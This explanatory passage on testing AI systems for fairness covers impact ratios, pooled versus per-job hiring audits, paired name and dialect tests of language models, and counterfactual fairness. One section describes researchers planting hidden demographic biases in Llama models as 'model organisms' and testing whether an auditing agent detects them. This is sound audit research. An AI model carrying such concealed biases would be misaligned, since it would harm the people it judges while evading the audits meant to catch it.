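All five criteria use only the group, the outcome and the model's output. Hardt and colleagues prove that tests limited to these three variables cannot distinguish between certain situations that have different causes and might call for different verdicts on fairness. For example, a gap in approval rates can look the same in the data whether it comes from discrimination or from where the lender recruited its customers.

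### The impact ratio and the z-test

In hiring, the employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so testers usually compare selection rates. The impact ratio for group $g$ is $s_g/s_m$, where $s_g$ is the group's selection rate and $s_m$ is the highest selection rate of any group. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a warning sign.

A two-proportion z-test checks whether chance could explain the gap:

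$$z = \frac{s_m - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}.$$

Here $n_m$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and $\hat{p}$ is their combined selection rate. If the model treats the groups alike, $z$ will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The two measures often give conflicting results, because $z$, like the chi-squared statistic, grows with the number of people. If an employer selects 12 of 20 White applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75 but $z$ is only 0.95. If it selects 50% of 10,000 White applicants and 48% of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.96 and $z$ is 2.8. Testers therefore often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a $z$ of at least 1.96 before they report adverse impact.

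The ratio also works poorly when an employer selects nearly everyone. If the employer selects 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but members of the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

### How pooling jobs hides a gap

Suppose a hiring model screens applicants for two jobs, and each job has 100 White and 100 Black applicants.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher | Size of z |
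|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Job 2 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Both jobs | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |

The pooled figures pass both tests, but the figures for job 1 clearly fail them. The higher rate for job 2 does not help Black applicants for job 1. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance.

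Pooling results across jobs can also produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any one job. Suppose a model recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, whatever their race. If 150 White and 50 Black people apply for the first job, and 50 White and 150 Black people apply for the second, the pooled rates are 65% for White applicants and 35% for Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.54, even though the model recommends both groups at the same rate for each job.

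### The pymetrics study

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this kind of masking in a real system. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications, all screened by the vendor pymetrics, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the employer's current staff play from how random people in its database play. The model then classifies each applicant as recommended or not recommended. The company tries to remove group disparities from each model before using it.

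With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, consistent with the company's earlier finding of no cause for concern.

The researchers then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. After they corrected for the number of tests, 82 (10.6%) remained. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883 positions (5.3%), and for White applicants it was 4 of 877.

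The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI reports this as 26% of Black applicants, but the paper gives that share as 30.7%. In the positions with adverse impact, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward if the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group.

Stanford HAI also says that the system "discriminated" in these positions, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not test for equal opportunity or predictive parity. They also did not know whom the employers hired, although they think an applicant without a recommendation was very likely to be rejected. The study does show that a vendor can pass a pooled audit while many of its models fail the same test individually. Official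 guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms includes a sample calculation that appears to pool data from different employers.

### Many tests at once

Testing position by position means running hundreds of tests, and some will show a difference by chance. If every model treated all groups alike, 772 tests at the 5% level would produce about 39 false alarms.

The researchers' correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions it flags. The tester ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and flags the first $k$ positions. Suppose that, of ten positions, four have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the other six have p-values above 0.2. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags the first three positions but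 not the fourth, which would have been significant at the 0.05 level if tested alone.

If the procedure works as intended, only about 4 of the 82 positions should be false alarms. The real number may be somewhat higher because the study compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and some group usually does best by chance. Comparing a group with the best of three others can make a false alarm up to three times as likely as comparing it with one group chosen beforehand. This effect is unlikely to explain most of the 82 positions.

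Some of the 54 positions that the correction removed probably had real disparities. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

### Combinations of attributes

A model can treat each race and each sex equally and still disadvantage a combination of the two. Suppose it recommends 60% of Black men and 60% of White women, but 30% of Black women and 30% of White men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 45% for each race and each sex, so separate tests for race and sex would show no difference.

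The remedy is to test the combinations, known as intersectional subgroups. In the pymetrics data, 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their subgroup, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of this increase comes from the method rather than from a problem that the test by race had missed. The best-treated of several race-and-sex subgroups will nearly always have a higher selection rate than the best-treated race, so dividing people more finely tends to lower everyone's impact ratio. The researchers describe the disparities for men and women as similar to those for their racial group.

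Finer division also leaves fewer people in each subgroup. One response, proposed by Kearns and colleagues, is to multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) cites the objection that this plays down unfair treatment of small groups. Under this weighting, a 50-point gap for 1% of applicants gets the same score as a 1-point gap for half of applicants.

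Ferrara and colleagues instead choose the test according to the size of the group. They compare a subgroup with everyone else and count the favourable and unfavourable decisions for each. If all four counts are at least 30, they use an ordinary large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally likely and then updates on the data. They draw many plausible values of the gap between the subgroup and everyone else from the result. If the middle 95% of those values excludes zero, the model fails the test for that subgroup.

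They tried this on models trained on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, splitting the data into training and test sets in 20 ways. For one small COMPAS subgroup, a fixed limit of 10 percentage points signalled unfairness in about half of the splits, depending on who was in the test set. The new test found insufficient evidence in every split. For one large Adult subgroup, the gap was below 10 points, but the test showed it was real.

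They also calculated how many refusals the test needs to detect a disadvantage in a small group. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 members of a group of 10 before the test detects a disadvantage. If it refuses 50% overall, it must refuse at least 9. If it refuses 90% overall, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model refuses every member. An employer that rejects 90% of applicants could therefore reject all 30 applicants from one group without failing the test.

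*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the same kind of confidence interval into a score, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. The score counts only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. In job 1 above, the gap is 20 points and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 34, so the score is about 6 points. In job 2, the interval includes zero, so the score is 0. The paper averages these scores over all subgroups to compare models. Small subgroups will mostly score 0 however the model treats them, so a low average may mean only that there were few people to test.

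A statistically significant result from a small test also needs careful interpretation. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks such as hiring, found an impact ratio below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons. The ratio was 0.77, and names that suggested White men had the lower rate. The gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the comparison used only 24 invented profiles, and the paper treats it as a reason to investigate further rather than a finding about a deployed system.

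### Missing demographic data

None of these tests works for people whose group is unknown. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Of the 1,746 positions, 974 had too little data to run the tests for Black applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted the total numbers of affected positions and applicants, and they very likely have. The 10.6% rate, however, could be too high or too low, because employers that let the vendor ask about race may differ from those that did not, and applicants who answer may differ from those who leave the question blank.

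The best remedy is to ask everyone and explain why, but some will still decline. Another is to estimate race from names or addresses. The researchers could not do this because they had no names. If errors in the estimates are unrelated to the decisions, they make gaps look smaller. For example, if a tester mislabels 20% of each group in job 1, the measured selection rates become 56% and 44% instead of 60% and 40%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79. A slightly higher error rate would lift it above the four-fifths threshold. But if employers mainly reject Black applicants whose names sound Black, the tester will label those applicants correctly and mislabel the ones who were treated better, and the estimated gap may be larger than the real one.

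## Paired tests that change only a name, pronoun or dialect

A hiring model that recommends fewer Black than White applicants may be responding to race, or to differences in experience, education or anything else in the applicants' files. A paired test separates these explanations by comparing the model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name at the top of a résumé. The tester doesn't need to know who would have done the job well, because both applicants have the same qualifications.

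### Matched job applications

Researchers first used the method on human employers. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. One of each kind had a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a White-sounding one, such as Emily Walsh.

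To choose the names, they searched birth certificates for first names that were much more common in one race than the other. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as such.

Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names. For Black-sounding names, the rate rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

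For 83% of advertisements, the employer called nobody, and for another 5% the employer called equal numbers from each group. Employers called more applicants with white-sounding names for 8.4% of advertisements and more with Black-sounding names for 3.5%. These figures don't show which employers discriminated, because an employer who calls only one of four applicants will always call more from one group than the other.

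### Adapting the test to language models

A tester can send a language model thousands of applications, and so can use many names to keep the results from depending on a few odd ones. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and gives men and women of the same race the same surnames.

The tester should also check that the model can identify the group being signalled. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names and a line about affiliations and, for some groups, languages. Four models identified the intended group in at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones. If a model treats Native American applicants like everyone else in such a test, it may have missed the signal.

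The next step is to make two copies of the same file, put a different name on each, and send both with the same prompt. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used 6,006 real job postings with four pairs of applicants for each. They asked 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

Suppose that in $b$ of $n$ pairs only the White-named applicant gets a "yes", and in $c$ pairs only the Black-named one does. The test then gives two results:

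$$\text{average difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{rate of changed decisions} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443 in 24,024 pairs. The average difference was 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, and the decision changed in 5.8% of pairs. Both results matter because changing the name can alter many decisions in each direction and still leave the average difference near zero.

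Some decisions would change even if the name stayed the same, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, submitted the same true-or-false questions to three Claude models twice, and 3% to 4% of the answers changed. Random changes tend to cancel out in the average difference between names, but they inflate the rate of changed decisions. A tester should therefore run identical inputs more than once and compare how often decisions change between names with how often they change between repeats. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero reduces these changes but does not guarantee identical answers.

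### What the pair isolates

A name can suggest a person's social class, age, region or citizenship as well as their race. Bertrand and Mullainathan examined class by comparing each first name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their babies that name, and found little relationship. But their study covered only applicants with racially distinctive names, which many Black Americans do not have.

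Adding more gender cues to a test makes the signal easier to notice but the results harder to interpret. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, the male and female versions of a résumé differed in names, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. Five models estimated a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

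The researchers then varied the name line (name, title and pronouns) and the wording separately on 300 résumés, using four models. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name line raised it for three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but for only one when they acted as the senior expert. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. A tester who compared only versions that differed in both name line and wording might have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's sex.

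A paired test changes only the signal and leaves the rest of the file the same, which limits what it can show about a real person. It would miss the bias against the fifteen women whom the invented lender refused over employment gaps, because changing "F" to "M" leaves the gap in the file. An analyst needs a causal model to follow the effects of sex through a person's career. When a paired test does find a difference, the result is easier to interpret because nothing else in the file changed.

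### Which groups language models favour

An early large test of a language model found it favouring groups that employers have historically disadvantaged. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote 70 yes-or-no questions with the help of a language model, on decisions such as loans, parole and job offers. They filled in different ages, races and genders, which gave 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability $p$ that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 would answer "yes". For each group $g$, they compared the log odds with those of a baseline person, a 60-year-old white man:

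$$\text{score}_g = \log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. Scores were positive for women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and negative for people over 60. When only names signalled race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was not statistically significant. Adding an instruction, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal, removed most of the differences.

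Gao and colleagues also tested later models. The table gives results for five of their 14 models, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

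No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.01 points for Black names, from Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.80 points for women, from Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, probably due to changes in post-training. The evidence for a change over time is weak, since GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023. Claude 2.0, also released in 2023, already favoured women and non-white people, so the reversal may reflect differences between developers as much as between years.

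*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested models in a Japanese setting and also found a preference for women. Across five models, female-named candidates scored 0.16 points higher on average than identical male-named ones, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The effect was strongest for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

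These results seem to conflict with the higher salaries that Keita and colleagues found for men. This is partly because the résumés in that study also differed in wording, and partly because the models were given a different task. The same model might recommend more women for interviews and still suggest paying them less, so a test of one decision doesn't reliably predict bias in another.

### Realistic prompts

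The bias a paired test finds can also depend on the details around the résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with short hiring prompts that included instructions not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Across all their tests, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates.

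The gaps depended on the prompt in ways that would be hard to predict. Three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no" for a job at Meta. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the phrases praising diversity from the Meta careers page text made little difference.

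The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not necessarily prevent this bias, because on anonymised résumés the models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over members of those from Georgetown and Emory.

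Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They averaged the activations for text about each group, used the difference between the two averages as a "race" or "gender" direction, and moved each new activation to the midpoint between the averages along that direction. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, although one smaller model lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. Their hiring prompts were only partly realistic because they still lacked detailed job descriptions.

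### Dialect

A paired test can also change the dialect of a text. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, as well as unmatched tweets in each dialect. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard American English. The same models were much more positive about African Americans when asked about them directly.

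In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the 2,019 pairs to three later models, including DeepSeek-V3, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models still rated African American English more negatively, and the gap grew when they were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. The gap also grew when the prompt named the dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models' prejudice did not show when race was explicit.

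Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, may contribute to this bias. One common method trains the assistant to give answers that a "reward model" scores highly. According to research summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), reward models often give higher scores to standard English than to African American English.

### Agents with assigned identities

Some tests assign an identity to the model itself. In Alexander, Li and colleagues' *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 20 characters from each group and chose between two actions in everyday situations. The researchers collected 506 situations in which choices differed by race, gender or political ideology. For example, only 25% of "very conservative" characters chose to complete the census online, while all characters in the other ideological groups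 did.

This collection doesn't show how common such bias is, because the researchers were looking for it. They began with 804 combinations of activity and characteristic, rewrote unsuccessful scenarios up to three times, and kept those with a p-value below 0.05. With four attempts each, up to about 19% of the combinations, or 150, could pass by chance. Most of the 506 they kept are probably not due to chance, since two other models ranked the groups in the same order in more than 90% of the 306 cases checked.

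However, the characters were not matched pairs. A language model had written each one a different background, personality and set of preferences, so some of the stereotypes may have come from those descriptions rather than from the choices. The other two models used the same characters, so their agreement does not rule this out.

Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. When different people saw the same two cases, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed, so popular judgement is an unreliable way to choose which cases an audit should review.

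### Question benchmarks

Developers often test models with a fixed set of questions instead of realistic decisions. The best-known set is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical question describes two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi with a phone app, and asks who struggled to use it. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds the missing information, which sometimes fits the stereotype and sometimes contradicts it.

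BBQ measures accuracy and the direction of the answers. Among answers other than "unknown", let $k$ be the share that follow the stereotype. The bias scores are

$$s_{\text{clear}} = 2k - 1, \qquad s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})(2k - 1),$$

with $k$ calculated separately for each version. A score of 0 means no lean and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 950 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and 40 of its 50 guesses follow the stereotype. Its ambiguous score is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, which looks tiny although 80% of the guesses were stereotyped.

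Companies publish such results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards, for example, have reported accuracy and bias for both versions of the questions. Readers need all four numbers, because a model that answers "unknown" to everything gets a perfect score on the ambiguous questions but fails when the text contains the answer. Good results on all four are still weak evidence about bias in hiring, because adding a few details about an employer brought bias back in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

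### Measuring what post-training changes

Testers can run the same pairs before and after post-training to find out whether it creates a bias. AlDahoul and Zaki did this for six model families. They asked models to judge political claims attributed to invented social media users, and varied details such as the user's job. They then measured how much more often a model doubted, for example, a line cook than an accountant, on a scale where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the chance of doubt is near 50%.

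After post-training with Tülu-3, a public training recipe, doubt about people in lower-status jobs rose by 0.021 in one model and 0.023 in another, less than one percentage point each. Meta's own post-training started from the same base model as one of these but produced no such rise. The team also describes three mistakes that had misled it earlier.

Multiplying the original gap by a model's improvement at telling true claims from false, then comparing it with the gap after post-training, can exaggerate the change in bias. One model improved about 2.5-fold, and the rescaled measure showed a rise in doubt of 0.069, when the actual change was 0.011. These figures imply a gap of about −0.039 before training and −0.028 after, so the model favoured lower-status users both times. Multiplying the negative starting gap by 2.5 produced most of the apparent rise.

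Drift is harder to notice. Training changed one model's reaction to a user's favourite colour by as much as 0.029, more than the effect of jobs. The researchers therefore measured changes in response to colours, star signs, seasons and pets. They subtracted the part that sampling error could explain, and called the variance left over $\sigma^2_{\text{drift}}$. A change $\Delta$ in the effect of jobs, with standard error $SE$, counted only if

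$$\Delta - 1.96\sqrt{SE^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{drift}}} > 0.$$

The 0.023 result barely passed, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.044.

A test can also produce plausible numbers after it has stopped working. After training, one model put at most 3% of its probability on the words "true" and "false", so comparing those two words gave the researchers almost no information. Other models could barely distinguish true claims from false ones, or did not treat users who had posted falsehoods before as less credible. Five of the 11 models the researchers tried failed at least one of these checks.

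In October 2026 they also tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. None was more suspicious of lower-status users. The researchers could not tell how post-training had affected these models because they had no access to earlier versions.

### Planting a bias to test the audit

An audit that finds no bias is reassuring only if it would have detected one. Researchers can check this by training a bias into a model, called a model organism, and asking auditors to find it. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three medical biases in versions of Llama 3.1: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They included matched cases without the triggering demographic so that the models would not give the biased answer to everyone.

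An AI agent then investigated 163 of these models and described any bias it found. It was best at finding racial bias, less good at finding sex bias and worst at finding age bias. Its success closely tracked how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Tools for reading or changing a model's internal state helped the agent find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias.

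When the researchers planted the bias by training a model to copy biased answers, they damaged its medical knowledge more than when they trained it to prefer those answers to alternatives. Among models with the race bias, those that kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Auditors may therefore learn little about an ordinary model from a successful audit of a damaged one.

Finding planted biases may also be too easy a test. The agent started with ten examples of the bias, which an ordinary auditor would not have. Its success depended heavily on the bias appearing in the models' reasoning, but the hiring bias that Karvonen and Marks found never appeared there.

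### Adding swapped copies to the training data

Developers can also use the idea behind paired tests to change a model. In counterfactual data augmentation, a developer copies each training example, swaps whatever signals group membership and keeps the label. If 80 of 100 sentences about doctors use "he" and 20 use "she", adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each.

In a gender swap, "her" can become "his" or "him" depending on the sentence, and a swap that produces a sentence about a man's pregnancy may teach the model something false. Swapping names requires a separate list of replacements, and changing the dialect requires translation.

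In a lender's table, swapping the sex column makes sex useless for predicting the label. Every combination of other characteristics $X$ and label $Y$ now appears equally often with each sex $A$, so

$$P(Y=1 \mid X, A=\text{woman}) = P(Y=1 \mid X, A=\text{man}) = P(Y=1 \mid X).$$

A model that learns these probabilities will pass a paired test that changes only the sex column. But the result is much the same as deleting that column, so the model can still penalise women for employment gaps.

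Swapping also copies errors in the labels. In the earlier example, loan officers marked 80 of 400 creditworthy women as bad risks, and none of the 400 creditworthy men. After the swapped copies are added, each sex has 800 creditworthy people, 80 of them wrongly labelled. The error rate falls from 20% to 10% for women and rises from zero to 10% for men.

Kondapally and colleagues tried a related method on dialect. They trained models to give both versions of a tweet the score that the standard English version had originally received. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when they compared the two versions.

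## What counterfactual fairness means and how it is computed

A counterfactual analyst, unlike a paired tester, works out how a woman's salary, work history and debts would have differed if she had been a man all her life, then checks whether the predictor would still have treated her the same way. This requires a model of what causes what.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, as Loftus and colleagues describe it, combines observed variables, such as sex and income, with unrecorded background factors. These factors stand for everything else that influences the observed variables. For income, they might include talent, luck and family connections. The model has a probability distribution for the background factors and, for each observed variable, an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes and background factors.

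A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop, so nothing can cause itself. A variable's descendants are the variables you can reach from it by following the arrows. Once we know a person's background factors, the equations determine every other variable in the model for that person. In this framework, a person and their counterfactual version are the same individual because they have the same background factors.

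An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations as they were. This is different from observing the value. Suppose people with rich parents are more likely both to own a car and to repay a loan, but owning a car has no effect on repayment. Car owners will then repay more often than non-owners, so $P(Y=1 \mid C=1)$ is greater than $P(Y=1 \mid C=0)$, where $C$ is car ownership and $Y$ is repayment. But giving everyone a car would not change the repayment rate, so $P(Y=1 \mid do(C=1)) = P(Y=1 \mid do(C=0))$.

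A counterfactual is the result of an intervention for one particular person. Calculating it takes three steps.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A tax authority uses a model to predict from people's income whether they have committed fraud. Income runs from 0 to 1, and nationality affects it:

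$$\text{income} = 0.5 + 0.2 \times \text{local} + U,$$

where "local" is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and $U$ is the background factor. Bob is a local man with an income of 0.9, and the model gives him a 20% probability of fraud.

1. *Abduction* recovers Bob's background factor from his record. It is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. *Action* sets "local" to 0 and keeps the income equation.
3. *Prediction* recalculates his income with the same background factor. As an immigrant, Bob would have had an income of 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

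To be counterfactually fair to Bob, the model must also give a 20% probability of fraud to an immigrant with an income of 0.7. If it gives 35%, it is unfair to him as an immigrant, even though nationality is not one of its inputs. Any model that uses only income and always gives a lower probability for a higher income will fail this test.

When a record fits more than one set of background factors, abduction gives the probability of each. Kusner and colleagues describe a case in which people get a job if they are qualified and the employer is not prejudiced against them. Suppose 80% of people are qualified, 20% of employers turn away all women, and the two are unrelated. A woman without a job is either unqualified (20% of women) or qualified but rejected out of prejudice (16%), so the chance that she is qualified is 16/36, or 44%. The prediction step carries this probability forward, giving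 her a 44% chance of having a job had she been a man.

### The definition

A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with characteristics $x$ and protected attribute $a$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_a = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take. Here $\hat{Y}_a$ is the prediction for the person as they are, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the one they would receive with the same background factors if their protected attribute were $a'$. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides because both sides are about the same person, and the actual record is the evidence about that person's background factors. In words, each possible prediction must be as likely for this person with a different race or sex as it is with their actual one.

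Most predictors always give the same score to the same file, so the left side is the score the person received, and their counterfactual score must match it with certainty. A lender that approves exactly the people who have jobs therefore fails, because it refuses the jobless woman but there is a 44% chance that it would have approved her had she been a man.

If a predictor adds random noise to its scores, counterfactual fairness requires only that the probabilities of its actual and counterfactual predictions match. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version in which the predictions themselves must be equal. They preferred the weaker one, partly because it is unclear whether adding independent noise would be unfair to anyone.

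The definition does not require accuracy, so a lender that refuses everybody satisfies it. It is stricter than requiring that an intervention on sex leave the average approval rate unchanged. Kusner and colleagues reject that weaker rule because it would allow a model to discriminate strongly against half the population as long as it favoured the other half equally. The invented lender did this on a small scale when it wrongly refused fifteen women and wrongly approved fifteen others.

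### Using only what the protected attribute does not affect

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to build the predictor only from variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. The proof follows the three steps.

1. Take a person with background factors $u$, and change their protected attribute $A$ from $a$ to $a'$. No other equation changes.
2. Let $W$ be a variable that is not a descendant of $A$. Its equation uses only its direct causes and background factors. None of those causes can be $A$ or a descendant of $A$, because $W$ would then be a descendant too.
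3. The same reasoning applies to the causes of $W$, to their causes, and so on back to variables that depend only on background factors. Since the background factors are still $u$, all of these variables keep their values, and so does $W$.
4. A predictor that uses only such variables therefore receives the same inputs, and gives the same output, whether $A$ is $a$ or $a'$.
5. This is true for every possible $u$, so it remains true when abduction gives only probabilities for $u$.

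No arrow leads into a background factor, so a predictor may use background factors as well, if the analyst can estimate them.

A mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not an effect of it, so under this result a lender that treated only the applicant's own race as protected could use the mother's race and still satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues reply that such a lender's list of protected attributes would be incomplete, because the list should normally include the causes of any attribute on it.

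### Red cars and heavily policed neighbourhoods

A predictor can also use a descendant of the protected attribute if the attribute's influence cancels out. This happens in the car insurance example, where people of one race like red cars more but have no more accidents. Let preference for red be $X = A + U$ and accidents be $Y = U$, where $A$ is race, coded 0 or 1, and $U$ is aggressiveness. Suppose half of drivers belong to each race, and aggressiveness has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to race.

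An insurer that leaves race out fits a regression of accidents on preference for red alone. Its slope is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.8.$$

If a driver had belonged to the red-loving race, $X$ would have been 1 higher, and the insurer would have predicted 0.8 more accidents. By omitting race, the insurer has made prices differ by race even though accident rates do not.

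An insurer that includes race in its regression gets $\hat{Y} = X - A$. Changing a driver's race raises both $X$ and $A$ by 1, so the prediction stays the same. Kusner and colleagues prove that including race has this effect in any linear model with the same causal graph.

A paired test would reverse both insurers' results. If a tester changes only the race on the form, the insurer that ignores race gives the same price and passes, while the one that uses race changes its prediction by 1 and fails. This in effect compares two different people, because a driver of the other race with the same liking for red must have a different level of aggressiveness.

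A model that includes race can still be counterfactually unfair if race also affects the label. In Kusner and colleagues' second example, a city predicts arrests to decide where to send police. Race influences where people live because housing is segregated, and heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests. Suppose $X = A + U$ measures how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood, and arrests are $Y = U + 0.5X$. A regression on $X$ and $A$ predicts arrests perfectly, with $\hat{Y} = 1.5X - A = 1.5U + 0.5A$, so changing a person's race changes the prediction by 0.5. A more accurate model would not help, because the arrests partly reflect race. A fair predictor would have to use only an estimate of $U$.

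### FairLearning

Kusner and colleagues' FairLearning algorithm builds such a predictor. The analyst has to supply the causal model.

1. For each person in the training data, use abduction to find the probable values of their background factors, and draw several values at random.
2. Replace the person's row with several copies, each with one of the drawn values and the same label.
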